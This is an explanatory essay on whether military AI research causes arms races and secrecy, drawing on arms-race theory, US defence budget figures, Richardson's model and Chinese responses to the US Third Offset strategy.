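# Does defence AI research drive arms races and secrecy?

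## What do arms race, security dilemma and defence AI research mean?

Defence AI research is the research, development and testing of artificial intelligence for military use. State laboratories and arms manufacturers under contract do this work, and commercial AI companies have joined them in recent years. The US Defense Department has funded AI research since the 1960s. Its interest grew after 2014, when it announced the Third Offset, a strategy for keeping its military lead through new technology. China, Russia and several European states now have their own military AI programmes.

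Critics say that defence AI research provokes rivals into arming, spreads secrecy and escapes public debate. Defenders answer that the threats exist anyway, and that a state that holds back will face them with worse equipment. These are claims about cause and effect, and their main terms can be used loosely or strictly.

### What counts as defence AI research

The most general defence AI research is basic research on how machines recognise objects, plan a series of actions or coordinate with one another, with no particular weapon in mind. Prototypes are closer to use. In its Air Combat Evolution programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, put AI software in control of a modified F-16 fighter and flew it against a human pilot.

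Much defence AI research does not produce weapons. Project Maven, one of the examples of military AI in Shkurti Özdemir's *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'* (2024), applies image recognition to drone video. Kot's *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025) describes the Pentagon's plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control as a single network for the sensors of all the US services, in which algorithms pick out a target and recommend a weapon to use against it. Military AI also includes autonomous aircraft, ships and tanks, which vary widely in how much human control they need. The operator of a Global Hawk surveillance drone may need only to give it a destination, while Shkurti Özdemir describes the Israeli Harpy drone as fully autonomous.

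Militaries also adapt commercial models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These models and the chips that train them are dual-use technologies, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Kot notes that when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, its Commerce Department cited the Chinese military's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Some analysts thought the real target was China's economy. Outsiders often find it hard to tell civilian from military use, which makes it harder to count who is doing defence research. A general-purpose model becomes part of defence AI research when someone adapts or tests it for a military task.

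In the United States, DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the services' own laboratories fund or conduct much of the early-stage defence AI research. The companies that build the systems range from established contractors such as Lockheed Martin to newer firms such as Palantir and Anduril. In Europe, national ministries run their own programmes through bodies such as Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the French procurement agency, the DGA, while the European Defence Fund pays for projects that involve several EU states. Companies there include Thales in France and Helsing in Germany. In China, two military institutions, the Academy of Military Science and the National University of Defense Technology, work alongside state-owned arms groups, and a policy of military-civil fusion brings in civilian universities and private firms. Russia relies more on the state, through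 the defence ministry, the Advanced Research Foundation (a rough counterpart to DARPA) and the state-owned conglomerate Rostec.

### Arms races

The phrase "arms race" dates from the 1850s, according to the encyclopedia.com entry *Arms Race*. In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined it as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states", or by two coalitions, that results from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He thought that a "general" race among many powers was either several two-sided races or no race at all. Later usage is less strict about the number of sides. In the sense needed for the argument over AI, an arms race is rapid competitive growth in the amount or quality of the arms of two or more rivals, where each side builds up at least partly because the others do.

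The last clause distinguishes an arms race from other military build-ups. A state may expand its forces to help an industry or reduce unemployment, or because it believes it needs a certain strength whatever others do. Huntington's example of such a build-up is the US Navy of the 1880s and 1890s, which grew for reasons apparently unconnected with any other power.

Rivals can compete in numbers or in technology. In a quantitative race, each side adds more of what it already has. For example, France reorganised its army in 1889 and called up a much larger share of its young men, and Germany added 20,000 soldiers the next year. In a qualitative race, each side tries to have better technology, as when steam replaced sail in the French and British fleets and iron then replaced wood. Most races mix the two. Competition in military AI is largely qualitative, although cheap autonomous drones could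 make numbers matter too. Huntington thought qualitative races were less likely than quantitative ones to end in war, but he had only thirteen cases, one of which was still under way when he wrote.

Rivals can be in an arms race without building the same weapons. For example, one side can build submarines while the other builds destroyers to hunt them. Likewise, a state that answers a rival's drones with jammers is reacting just as much as one that builds its own drones.

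Analysts disagree about whether military AI fits the definition. The Washington think tank CNAS rejects the "arms race" label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), partly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Kot keeps the label as a metaphor for the wider contest to develop and adopt AI across whole economies.

### The security dilemma

Two states that both want peace can still end up in an arms race. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic explanation. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too, and none ever feels safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, made the narrower point that many of the things a state does to make itself safer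 make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows worry only burglars, but a navy that keeps a country's shipping lanes open can also raid a neighbour's coast.

A hypothetical case shows how this could work with AI. One state writes software that combines satellite images and radar to detect preparations for a missile attack, and it wants the software only for warning. But software that can find mobile missile launchers can also guide a strike on them, so the neighbour that owns the launchers has to plan for that use too. The neighbour buys more launchers, adds decoys and starts its own detection project. The first state sees the extra launchers, interprets the project as an interest in finding targets, and concludes that its original worry was justified.

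Jervis used two simple games to show what is at stake in such a choice. In both, each state either holds back or arms. The table shows how one state ranks the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1st | 2nd |
| It arms, the rival holds back | 2nd | 1st |
| Both arm | 3rd | 3rd |
| It holds back, the rival arms | 4th | 4th |

In the Stag Hunt, both states most prefer mutual restraint, but they may not achieve it because each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would most like to arm alone, so arming is the only rational move in a single round, though restraint becomes possible if the game continues indefinitely. In both games, the worst outcome for a state is to hold back while the other arms, and fear of this drives the security dilemma most strongly. Planners can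 become so absorbed in this fear that they overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covers what would follow if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but doesn't mention the possibility that neither would.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on circumstances. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. For example, opponents of a crash programme for the American hydrogen bomb argued that the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Rosato (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in the dilemma and almost always respond by competing. If that is right, how any one state designs or describes its AI programme matters much less.

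### Two readings of a rival's build-up

If a rival doubles its spending on autonomous drones, officials must decide whether to match it, and the answer depends on why the rival is arming. MIT OpenCourseWare's *17.40F17 American Foreign Policy Lecture Slides* (2017) compare two models that political scientists have for this problem.

In the spiral model, pressure backfires. One state arms or threatens because it believes this will make the other more careful. The other becomes frightened or offended and grows more hostile, so the first decides it was too mild and presses harder. Two states with a minor quarrel can reach the edge of war this way, and the remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, the mistake is to give ground. The rival concludes that its threats worked and makes more of them. When the conciliatory state finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it and goes too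 far. The remedy is to be unyielding from the start. In military AI, someone who accepts the spiral model will see the drone budget as a reason for talks or restraint, while someone who accepts the deterrence model will fear that restraint invites attack.

Neither model fits every rival. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, the choice between them depends above all on whether the other state has large aims that it doesn't admit to, and also on whether it recognises that it has them. A state that has such aims but sincerely believes it is the injured party may be outraged by firmness, so concessions are safer even in that case.

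A spiral and a security dilemma are closely related but not identical. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes uses "spiral" only for conflicts driven by misperception. A security dilemma doesn't require misperception, since two governments can judge each other's present intentions correctly and still arm because neither can guarantee what its successors will do.

It is difficult to tell from outside which model fits. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) warned that conduct alone seldom settles the matter, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. He advised historians to consult the archives, but did not expect a clear answer even there. The most useful archives on current AI programmes are closed.

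### Rivals abroad and pressures at home

Both models assume action-reaction, in which one state's programme causes a rival to start or enlarge its own. A second explanation is domestic drivers, which are causes inside the state, such as a service that wants a new mission, a firm that wants a contract, a researcher who wants a grant or a politician who wants jobs in the district. The scholar Barry Buzan added a third, the technological imperative, and Shkurti Özdemir applies all three to AI. On this view, technology advances independently of these causes, and armed forces adopt it because it is available. Two states could then adopt the same AI systems at the same time without either having prompted the other.

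In practice the causes are hard to separate, because people with domestic interests are often the ones who describe the threat. Huntington observed that politicians, agencies and private groups tend to believe the intelligence estimates that support policies they already favour. In 1914 Germany estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than the German army, while France estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than the French. Their estimates for the armies of third countries agreed. A budget speech that names a foreign rival is therefore weak evidence of action-reaction, since the speaker might have wanted the money anyway.

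### Secrecy and public deliberation

Defence AI is subject to two kinds of secrecy. Classification is a government's legal restriction on who may see information, on the ground that disclosure would damage national security. Officials and contractors who break it can usually be prosecuted. Commercial confidentiality is when a company withholds information to protect its business, using trade-secret law, non-disclosure agreements and contract terms. Both can apply to the same targeting system. The ministry may classify the system's performance while the supplier keeps the training data from competitors, and lifting one restriction leaves the other in place.

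Public deliberation means open discussion among people outside a programme about whether and how to pursue it, while the decision can still change. They need enough information to weigh the reasons and a way to get their conclusions to the people who decide. A press release after the contract is signed does not meet that standard, nor does a closed briefing to a few legislators, though the briefing may be a valuable check.

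### What would count as evidence

Showing that defence AI research drives an arms race requires evidence that a rival noticed a research programme, changed its own plans because of it, and would not have made the change otherwise.

A naval case from the 1860s shows what good evidence of an arms race looks like. In the autumn of 1860 France began a programme of ten more ironclad warships. Britain learned of it in February 1861 and, in Huntington's account, responded by adding nine ironclads to its own fleet. The case is strong because we know when Britain found out and that it changed its plans soon after. The Admiralty also made the largest timber request in its history that year, which suggests Britain would otherwise have kept building wooden ships. Britain already had some ironclads under way, so the French programme accounts only for the extra nine. An AI programme might likewise speed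 up or enlarge a rival's work without having started it, and that would still count as driving an arms race.

The condition that a state must notice its rival's arms links arms races to secrecy. Huntington held that a race requires some knowledge of the other side's arms, since a state cannot respond to a programme it knows nothing about. But partial knowledge can be worse than full knowledge. In 1909 Britain authorised four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected Germany of building more than it had announced. With better information, Britain might not have authorised them.

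Similarly, defence work causes secrecy when someone restricts information because of that work and would otherwise have left it open. This happens, for example, if a company used to publish its safety tests and stops because a contract with a defence ministry forbids it. A company that already hides its model's inner workings from competitors does not become more secretive merely by selling the model to the ministry.

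## Is there an arms race in military AI?

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". In 2018 the Pentagon's research chief, Michael Griffin, called for more spending on AI but said the United States was not yet in such a race. By 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, worried about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". CNAS notes that both critics and supporters of military AI use the phrase "arms race". Whether it is accurate depends on how one defines an arms race and what one counts.

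### The argument that AI is not a weapon

Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, has made the best-known case against the "arms race" label. In the CNAS article, he builds on Heather Roff's claim that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks, which changed factories and offices as well as armies.

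States may well be racing to adopt AI across their economies, and the winners could become stronger militarily. Scharre cites industrialisation as a precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent of the world's manufacturing output, up from about a quarter in 1790, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. Few people would call industrialisation an arms race, even though it had these military results.

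The argument works well against loose uses of "arms race", such as treating every new chatbot or data centre as an armament, but it is weaker against a narrower claim about weapons that contain AI. The steam engine was also a general-purpose technology, yet Britain and France competed to put it in warships. Two states can likewise race to build better autonomous drones, even though AI has other uses.

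Scharre thinks the competition is still risky even if it isn't called an arms race. He argues that governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and deploy systems whose accidents could escalate a conflict.

### AI's share of the US defence budget

In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Scharre also argued that spending on military AI is too low to count as an arms race. He said academics define an arms race as above-normal defence spending driven by competition between two countries, as in the battleship race of the early twentieth century and the nuclear race. He cited a Bloomberg search of the US defence budget from a couple of years earlier, which put AI's share at about 1 per cent. When senior officials call AI their top priority, he answers that the budget shows their real priority is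 the F-35 fighter.

The Pentagon's own *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) has since listed $13.4 billion for "Autonomous & Remotely Operated Systems" in a total request of $961.6 billion for fiscal year 2026. That is 1.4 per cent, close to Bloomberg's estimate. The $13.4 billion is also slightly more than the $13.1 billion in the same request for 47 F-35s with their spares and development, so Scharre's comparison holds only if some of the $13.4 billion is not for AI.

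Much of the Pentagon's requested autonomy budget is probably not for AI. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, this was the first time the department had given autonomy its own budget category. The request includes $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems, which leaves about $1.4 billion for everything else. Some of these vehicles depend on a remote pilot and may contain little AI, while AI that sorts intelligence reports or schedules repairs falls outside the category. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows how hard it is to count this spending, and Scharre says the Pentagon itself has no good answer.

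The request for fiscal year 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027, is far larger. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, puts $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". That is 7.1 per cent of the $1,450 billion total. The share varies greatly with what is counted as AI.

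| What one counts | Amount | Share of total request |
|---|---|---|
| 2026: all autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4bn | 1.4% |
| 2026: the same, without the vehicles | about $1.4bn | 0.1% |
| 2027: the whole technology and autonomy section | $102.5bn | 7.1% |
| 2027: drones and defences against them | $53.6bn | 3.7% |
| 2027: AI infrastructure and AI projects | $48.9bn | 3.4% |
| 2027: AI projects without the infrastructure | $2.9bn | 0.2% |

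The 2027 figures cover only one part of the request, and the regular budget contains more AI work. Some of the items are much closer to weapons than others. In the drone programme, $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems and $14.4 billion would defend more than 250 sites against drones. Another $13.5 billion would go to a supply network of leased sites and container platforms, and $4.3 billion to personnel, exercises and upkeep. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together. The $46 billion for infrastructure would replace scattered clusters of AI chips with a shared, largely government-owned computing system, partly because the department considers the current arrangement wasteful. The $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" could be the item most relevant to an arms race, but the department has classified its details.

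Most of the drone money would go to one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests systems with US commandos. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the group's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, which Bloomberg thought might be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

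However, Congress may never provide the money. All $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package of one-time funds. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the administration wants to pass the package through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In November 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

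The regular spending bills would replace only part of the money in the one-time package. The autonomous warfare group's request is $54.6 billion, of which $53.6 billion is in that package. The House Appropriations Committee gave the group $1 billion, which equals the remainder. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the regular budget. Munitions contracts and missile defence appear to take about $50 billion of that, so at most about $19 billion could go to drones, AI and everything else.

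Money that Congress approves can also be slow to reach a programme. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that almost a year after the previous reconciliation law passed, the government had committed only half of the law's defence funds. Scharre's 1 per cent is fair for the 2026 request but much too low for what the Pentagon now wants. The share it will spend in 2027 is still unknown.

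### Karaca's four conditions

A master's thesis from the Middle East Technical University in Ankara applies a stricter test. Karaca (2026), in *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, draws four conditions for an arms race from the realist literature in international relations:

- The two states disagree about the balance of power between them.
- They have a functional military relationship, which means roughly that each plans its forces with the other in mind.
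- A new technology is available that lends itself to new weapons.
- Both states' defence spending rises suddenly and keeps rising.

Karaca finds that the United States and China meet all of these conditions except the one on spending. Military expenditure has not risen suddenly and continuously in both countries, so he concludes that they are not in an AI arms race.

A condition of this kind is useful because all armed forces modernise, and without some test of speed, any two rivals that bought new computers would count as being in an arms race. But total military spending is a poor way to apply the test to AI, because AI is a small part of it. If the Pentagon had doubled its $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, total US military spending would have risen by only 1.4 per cent. That total often changes by more than this for other reasons. For example, it fell by about 5 per cent between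 2024 and 2025, when it no longer included emergency funds for Ukraine and Israel.

A state can also pay for new technology by giving up old technology. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described such a plan in June 2026. If the one-time package fails, the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones and autonomous systems. The US arsenal would then change quickly while total spending stayed flat. Something similar may have happened before. The Pentagon announced the Third Offset in 2014, and by its own figures, total spending in 2015 was $560 billion, the lowest of any year from 2010 to 2026. A test based on total spending would have missed the start of that effort.

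Total spending can also overstate an arms race in AI. Karaca finished his thesis in February 2026, two months before the Pentagon published a budget request about 50% larger than the previous year's. If Congress granted it in full, US spending would show the sudden rise that Karaca did not find. Yet much of the increase has little to do with AI. The one-time package includes $113 billion for the defence industry and its supply of minerals, $47 billion for munitions and $36 billion mainly for barracks and other facilities. Rogers said that any smaller package would have to deal with the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. For the increase to be part of an arms race, China's spending would also have to rise, and both increases would have to last.

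An analyst could cite the US defence budget as evidence for or against an arms race, depending on how they measure it. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes its recommendation of nearly $1.1 trillion as the largest regular defence budget in US history after adjusting for inflation. It also points out that this is only 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

Karaca's result is best read as a finding about total military spending. It shows that AI has not set off a general arms race between the United States and China of the kind that drives up both countries' budgets. They could still be racing in AI-enabled weapons within budgets that grow at an ordinary pace. Testing that would require several years of comparable figures for such weapons from both countries, but the American figures began only with the 2026 budget request, and China publishes nothing equivalent.

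### Programmes and targets in the United States, China and Russia

The case for the label depends less on totals than on what the three countries are building and what they say it is for.

American officials describe their aim in competitive terms. The Star's *The AI race*, a South China Morning Post report from February 2026, quotes a January Pentagon strategy that aims to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". In June a Senate committee approved a defence policy bill that would create a combatant command, one of the military's top-level headquarters, for robotic and autonomous systems. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that it would help the services "go fast". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. However, Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder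 Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that its start-up money depends on the reconciliation bill, whose passage is doubtful.

Some American systems are already in wide use. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes GenAI.mil, a platform that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its 3 million staff secure access to commercial AI models. This is some evidence against Scharre's estimate that the US military is five to ten years behind the frontier in adopting AI. But he was mainly concerned with changing how brigades fight, which is much harder than giving office workers a chatbot.

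China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its goal "intelligentised" warfare, meaning the use of AI throughout its operations. Its September 2025 parade in Beijing included uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles, and its procurement offices have published thousands of AI-related contract notices. China's stated targets of a modernised military by 2035 and world-class forces by 2049 cover the whole military, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. Samuel Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the South China Morning Post that the PLA was still in the early stages of intelligentisation.

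It is unclear who is ahead. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told the same newspaper that she doubted anyone was confident of an American lead in military AI, and that "people really do see it as a highly contested race". She also thought both countries were struggling to get value from the technology. That fits Scharre's alternative description of an "adoption competition". He expects US and Chinese forces to have access to roughly the same AI, so the advantage will go to whichever military reorganises itself better. In his view, a lead of six to twelve months for one country's laboratories means little if its military takes years to use what they produce.

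Russia's position in an AI arms race is the hardest of the three to judge. Bego reports that Russia spends little on AI by world standards but hopes to use it to rebuild much of its military. Both Russia and Ukraine increasingly use AI to support decisions and to expand their drone operations. Bego warns against overstating how autonomous the drones are, since AI mainly helps Ukrainian pilots lock on to targets and get past Russian jamming. Scharre similarly says that people still control most of the drones at the front remotely, and that the drones do not yet work together as swarms. The war has produced a very fast contest between drones and countermeasures, but AI has so far played a supporting part in it.

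### Private investment

Private investment in defence grew to more than $48 billion in 2025, according to Bego, driven by large funding rounds for AI and drone companies. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October, more than double their total for all of 2024. Venture investment in dual-use AI in the EU rose by around 80 per cent from 2024 to 2025, from a low base. US investment in defence technology is still about three times that of the European members of NATO combined.

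These numbers are less reliable than they look. Bego takes the $48 billion from a report that the data company PitchBook published in August 2025, which cannot have recorded a full year's investment. The total also covers defence companies in general, including many that do little AI.

Even accurate investment figures would not show why the money is being invested. Investors buy shares in a drone company because they expect governments to order drones. Bego traces much of the renewed interest to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and also describes governments that see defence technology as a source of jobs, exports and independence from foreign suppliers. A boom with those causes makes more weapons available and would make an arms race easier to sustain. But Munich and Paris are not in an arms race with each other when both fund drone start-ups, and the figures combine investment in allied,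 rival and uninvolved countries.

### What each measure leaves out

No single measure can settle the question, and all of them work better for the United States than for China or Russia.

| Measure | Useful for | Main gaps | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | A government's plans and priorities | Classified and mixed budget lines; research that companies fund themselves | China announces a total, but there is no reliable AI figure for either state |
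| Contracts | Who supplies what to whom | Money actually paid; work in state laboratories | China publishes some notices; Russian evidence is very thin |
| Patents | Where inventors are active | Military use; trade secrets and classified inventions | Civilian filings reveal little about the armed forces |
| Deployments | What forces have in hand | Quality of the software; how much autonomy they use | Parades and battlefield reports, both selective |
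| Private investment | What investors expect governments to buy | State-owned firms; reasons for the demand | Western figures are much fuller |

Defence budgets understate military AI because commercial companies now pay for most of the underlying research, which was not the case with battleships. According to Bego, large US technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, while the Pentagon's contracts with leading AI companies that July were worth up to $200 million each. A military can therefore acquire a very capable model for a tiny fraction of its development cost, with little effect on the defence budget.

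There is no dependable figure for China's spending on military AI alone, so nobody can say whether its share is above or below the American one, or how fast it is growing. China's official defence budget for 2025 was 1.78 trillion yuan, or about $245 billion, and a disputed estimate puts Chinese AI spending at $70 billion.

Contract data can also be wrong by a wide margin. The US Army's 2025 contract with Palantir has a ceiling of $10 billion, but the army could buy much less. Bego cites an estimate of $53 billion for Pentagon contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. These contracts can include ordinary cloud computing, so the figure alone is weak evidence of spending on AI. Patents are an even less direct measure of military use. An engineer who patents a better way to recognise objects in video may intend it for a car, a warehouse or a missile, and the military may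 use the idea without filing a patent.

Deployments come closest to what arms race scholars have traditionally counted, but AI makes them harder to count. Scharre points out that a country can compare its aircraft and tanks with another's and conclude that it would lose a war, but has no good way to compare swarming algorithms without fighting. Two drones that look identical may have very different abilities without a pilot, and a software update can change those abilities overnight. Warships have also had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s, so a simple count of autonomous weapons would include many that predate the present competition.

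### Which definitions fit

Military AI is not an arms race by Scharre's definition, which requires competition between two rivals to push their defence spending above normal levels. The 2027 budget request would bring the United States closer to meeting that definition, but Congress has not approved the money, and there is no sign of a matching surge in Chinese spending. Military AI is not an arms race by Karaca's definition either, because that also depends on total spending.

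Huntington's older definition, a progressive and competitive peacetime increase in armaments, fits the United States and China better. Both are adding uncrewed and AI-enabled weapons, and American officials, at least, describe the effort as a contest. The fit is still uncertain because outsiders can see China's increase in parades and contract notices but cannot measure it well. Russia's fastest growth has come during its war with Ukraine, so it falls outside this peacetime definition.

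Under the broader definition, an arms race is rapid competitive growth in the amount or quality of rivals' arms, whether or not budgets rise. The United States and China probably meet the growth requirement, mainly in the quality of their weapons. There is too little evidence to say whether Russia does. But each side must also be building up at least partly because of the other, and neither budgets nor parades can establish that.

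## Do states expand military AI because their rivals do?

The United States and China could be expanding their military AI because each is reacting to the other, or because each has its own reasons. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races shows how these explanations can both be true, though people often treat them as competing.

### Richardson's model

In the model, x is one state's level of arms and y is its rival's. The state adds arms at this rate:

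dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The first term, ky, is the state's reaction to its rival. The more arms the rival has, the faster the state adds its own, and k sets how strongly it reacts. The second term, −ax, is what Richardson called fatigue. Arms are expensive, so the more a state has, the more reluctant it is to add more. He called the third term, g, grievance. It covers everything that makes the state arm regardless of the rival's arms, which can include an old quarrel or a domestic driver, such as a firm that wants contracts. The rival has an equation of the same form, dy/dt = lx − by + h.

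If the two states are identical and k is smaller than a, each state's arms settle at g/(a − k). The table shows the result when a = 1 and g = 10.

| Strength of reaction (k) | Level at which each state's arms settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 or more | They grow without limit |

When k is 0, each state ignores the other and has 10 units. When k is 0.9, each has 100 units, because reacting to the other multiplies the effect of the same domestic pressures by ten. Without those pressures (g = 0), both states would gradually disarm as long as k was below 1.

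A purely domestic cause in one state can also lead its rival to arm. Suppose k is 0.5 and both states have 20 units. A lobbying campaign in the first state raises its g from 10 to 16. The first state ends up with 28 units and its rival with 24. The rival's four extra units are all a reaction to the first state's increase. Of the first state's eight extra units, six come directly from the lobbying and two from its reaction to the rival's increase. An analyst who studied only the first state would mostly blame the lobbyists, while one who studied only the rival would blame the first state.

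Two states need not react equally strongly to each other. Their arms levels settle as long as the product of their fatigue terms, ab, is greater than the product of their reaction terms, kl. With a and b both at 1, one state could have a reaction strength of 2 and the race would still settle if the other's were 0.4. So even proof that China reacts strongly to the United States would not show that the two are in a spiral, because the United States would also have to react to China.

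Slow reactions can also destabilise an arms race. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) models two states that each act on old information. A state that ought to slow down keeps building because it has not yet registered the new arms levels, and later it cuts back too far. If the delay is long enough, these swings grow and arms levels never settle, even when ab is greater than kl. For the identical states above, with all rates measured per year, the formula puts the limit on the delay at just over a year when k is 0.5 and about ten months when k is 0.9. Faria and Martynyuk interpret the delay as the time a country needs for intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory construction. The result is a poor argument for hasty rearmament, because the equations also delay a state's own restraint. Nobody has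 measured any of these quantities for military AI.

It is hard to measure how much states arm in response to their rivals, even with ordinary weapons. Richardson tested his model on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took its accelerating growth as support. But as the economist Ron Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, spending could also accelerate because a military-industrial lobby in each country keeps winning bigger budgets, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Smith reports that most surveys of later research find only limited statistical evidence for stable reactions of the kind Richardson described. India and Pakistan's spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted the model better than most, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

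Budget figures for military AI are too recent and too incomplete for a test like this. Researchers can instead look at what officials and military specialists knew about a rival's work, what they wrote about it, and what their governments then did.

### How China reacted to the Third Offset

US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset strategy in November 2014, and Chinese military writers began discussing it almost immediately. *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (Wood, 2016) found regular coverage in the official press and in specialist journals. Ye Jianjun, a professor at a Chinese military academy, called the American plan "Cold War thinking". Wood concluded that Chinese defence policymakers were clearly reacting to the strategy, though he wanted a more thorough study of authoritative publications.

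China was already modernising its forces before the Third Offset. Wood traces the goals of that modernisation to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States showed what precision weapons could do. In 2016 China was still developing its own versions of the previous generation of American technology, such as satellite navigation and stealth aircraft. The Third Offset could therefore change the direction or pace of China's modernisation, but it could not have started it.

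Chinese analysts also disagreed about what the strategy was for. Fan (2017), in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, sorted hundreds of Chinese papers into three views. Some writers thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into a military competition that favoured the United States. Others thought it was a hoax to hide American weaknesses. A third group took it at face value, as an attempt to keep a technological lead. Fan, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, mostly agreed with the third group and thought the Americans were anxious about their relative decline.

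The idea of a trap comes from the Cold War. Fan believes that the Second Offset, the earlier American investment in technologies such as stealth and precision weapons, contributed to the collapse of the Soviet economy. He expected China and Russia to have learned from this. A government that suspects a trap may respond to a rival's programme with restraint instead of imitation. Fan predicted that China would avoid a tit-for-tat competition and follow a policy of "I do my things in my way".

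The difference might be smaller than it sounds, because Fan's two lists overlap. He named space, undersea technology and automated unmanned weapons among the priorities of the Third Offset, then said he expected China to invest in aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare. A country can choose its own methods and still be responding to a rival. Fan was also writing for an American research programme with US Army funding, and he may have wanted to reassure that audience.

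An essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, makes a stronger causal claim. It argues that China's reaction to the Third Offset shaped the PLA's priorities under Xi Jinping, and that American concepts intensified a modernisation already under way. Xi made AI an official military priority in October 2017, when he called on the armed forces to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". That was almost three years after Hagel's speech, so other causes may also have contributed.

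### What Chinese military specialists wrote

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, gives the most systematic evidence on how Chinese specialists saw the United States. It covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database with the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, a total of more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities or companies, and they included officers, defence engineers and policy analysts.

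The earliest article, from 1988, described American decision-support software and called on China to have "some sense of urgency" about it. Few others followed until 2015, when the number began to rise quickly. Of the 140 articles, 90 mention the United States, which is named more often than all other foreign countries combined.

Some of the writers were alarmed. In 2017 Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote that the Americans had launched the Third Offset to widen the gap with potential opponents and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University argued in 2016 that AI differed from earlier military technology. A country could modernise its vehicles late by buying new ones, but if it fell behind in AI it might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

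Hu's article is one of the few pieces of evidence that point to a particular American research project. He wrote that the Chinese had taken inspiration from Deep Green, a DARPA project on software to help commanders foresee how a battle might develop. According to the Hoover essay, the PLA is also interested in "cognitive electronic warfare", which uses machine learning to adapt to an enemy's radio and radar signals, partly because it is concerned about American work in the same field.

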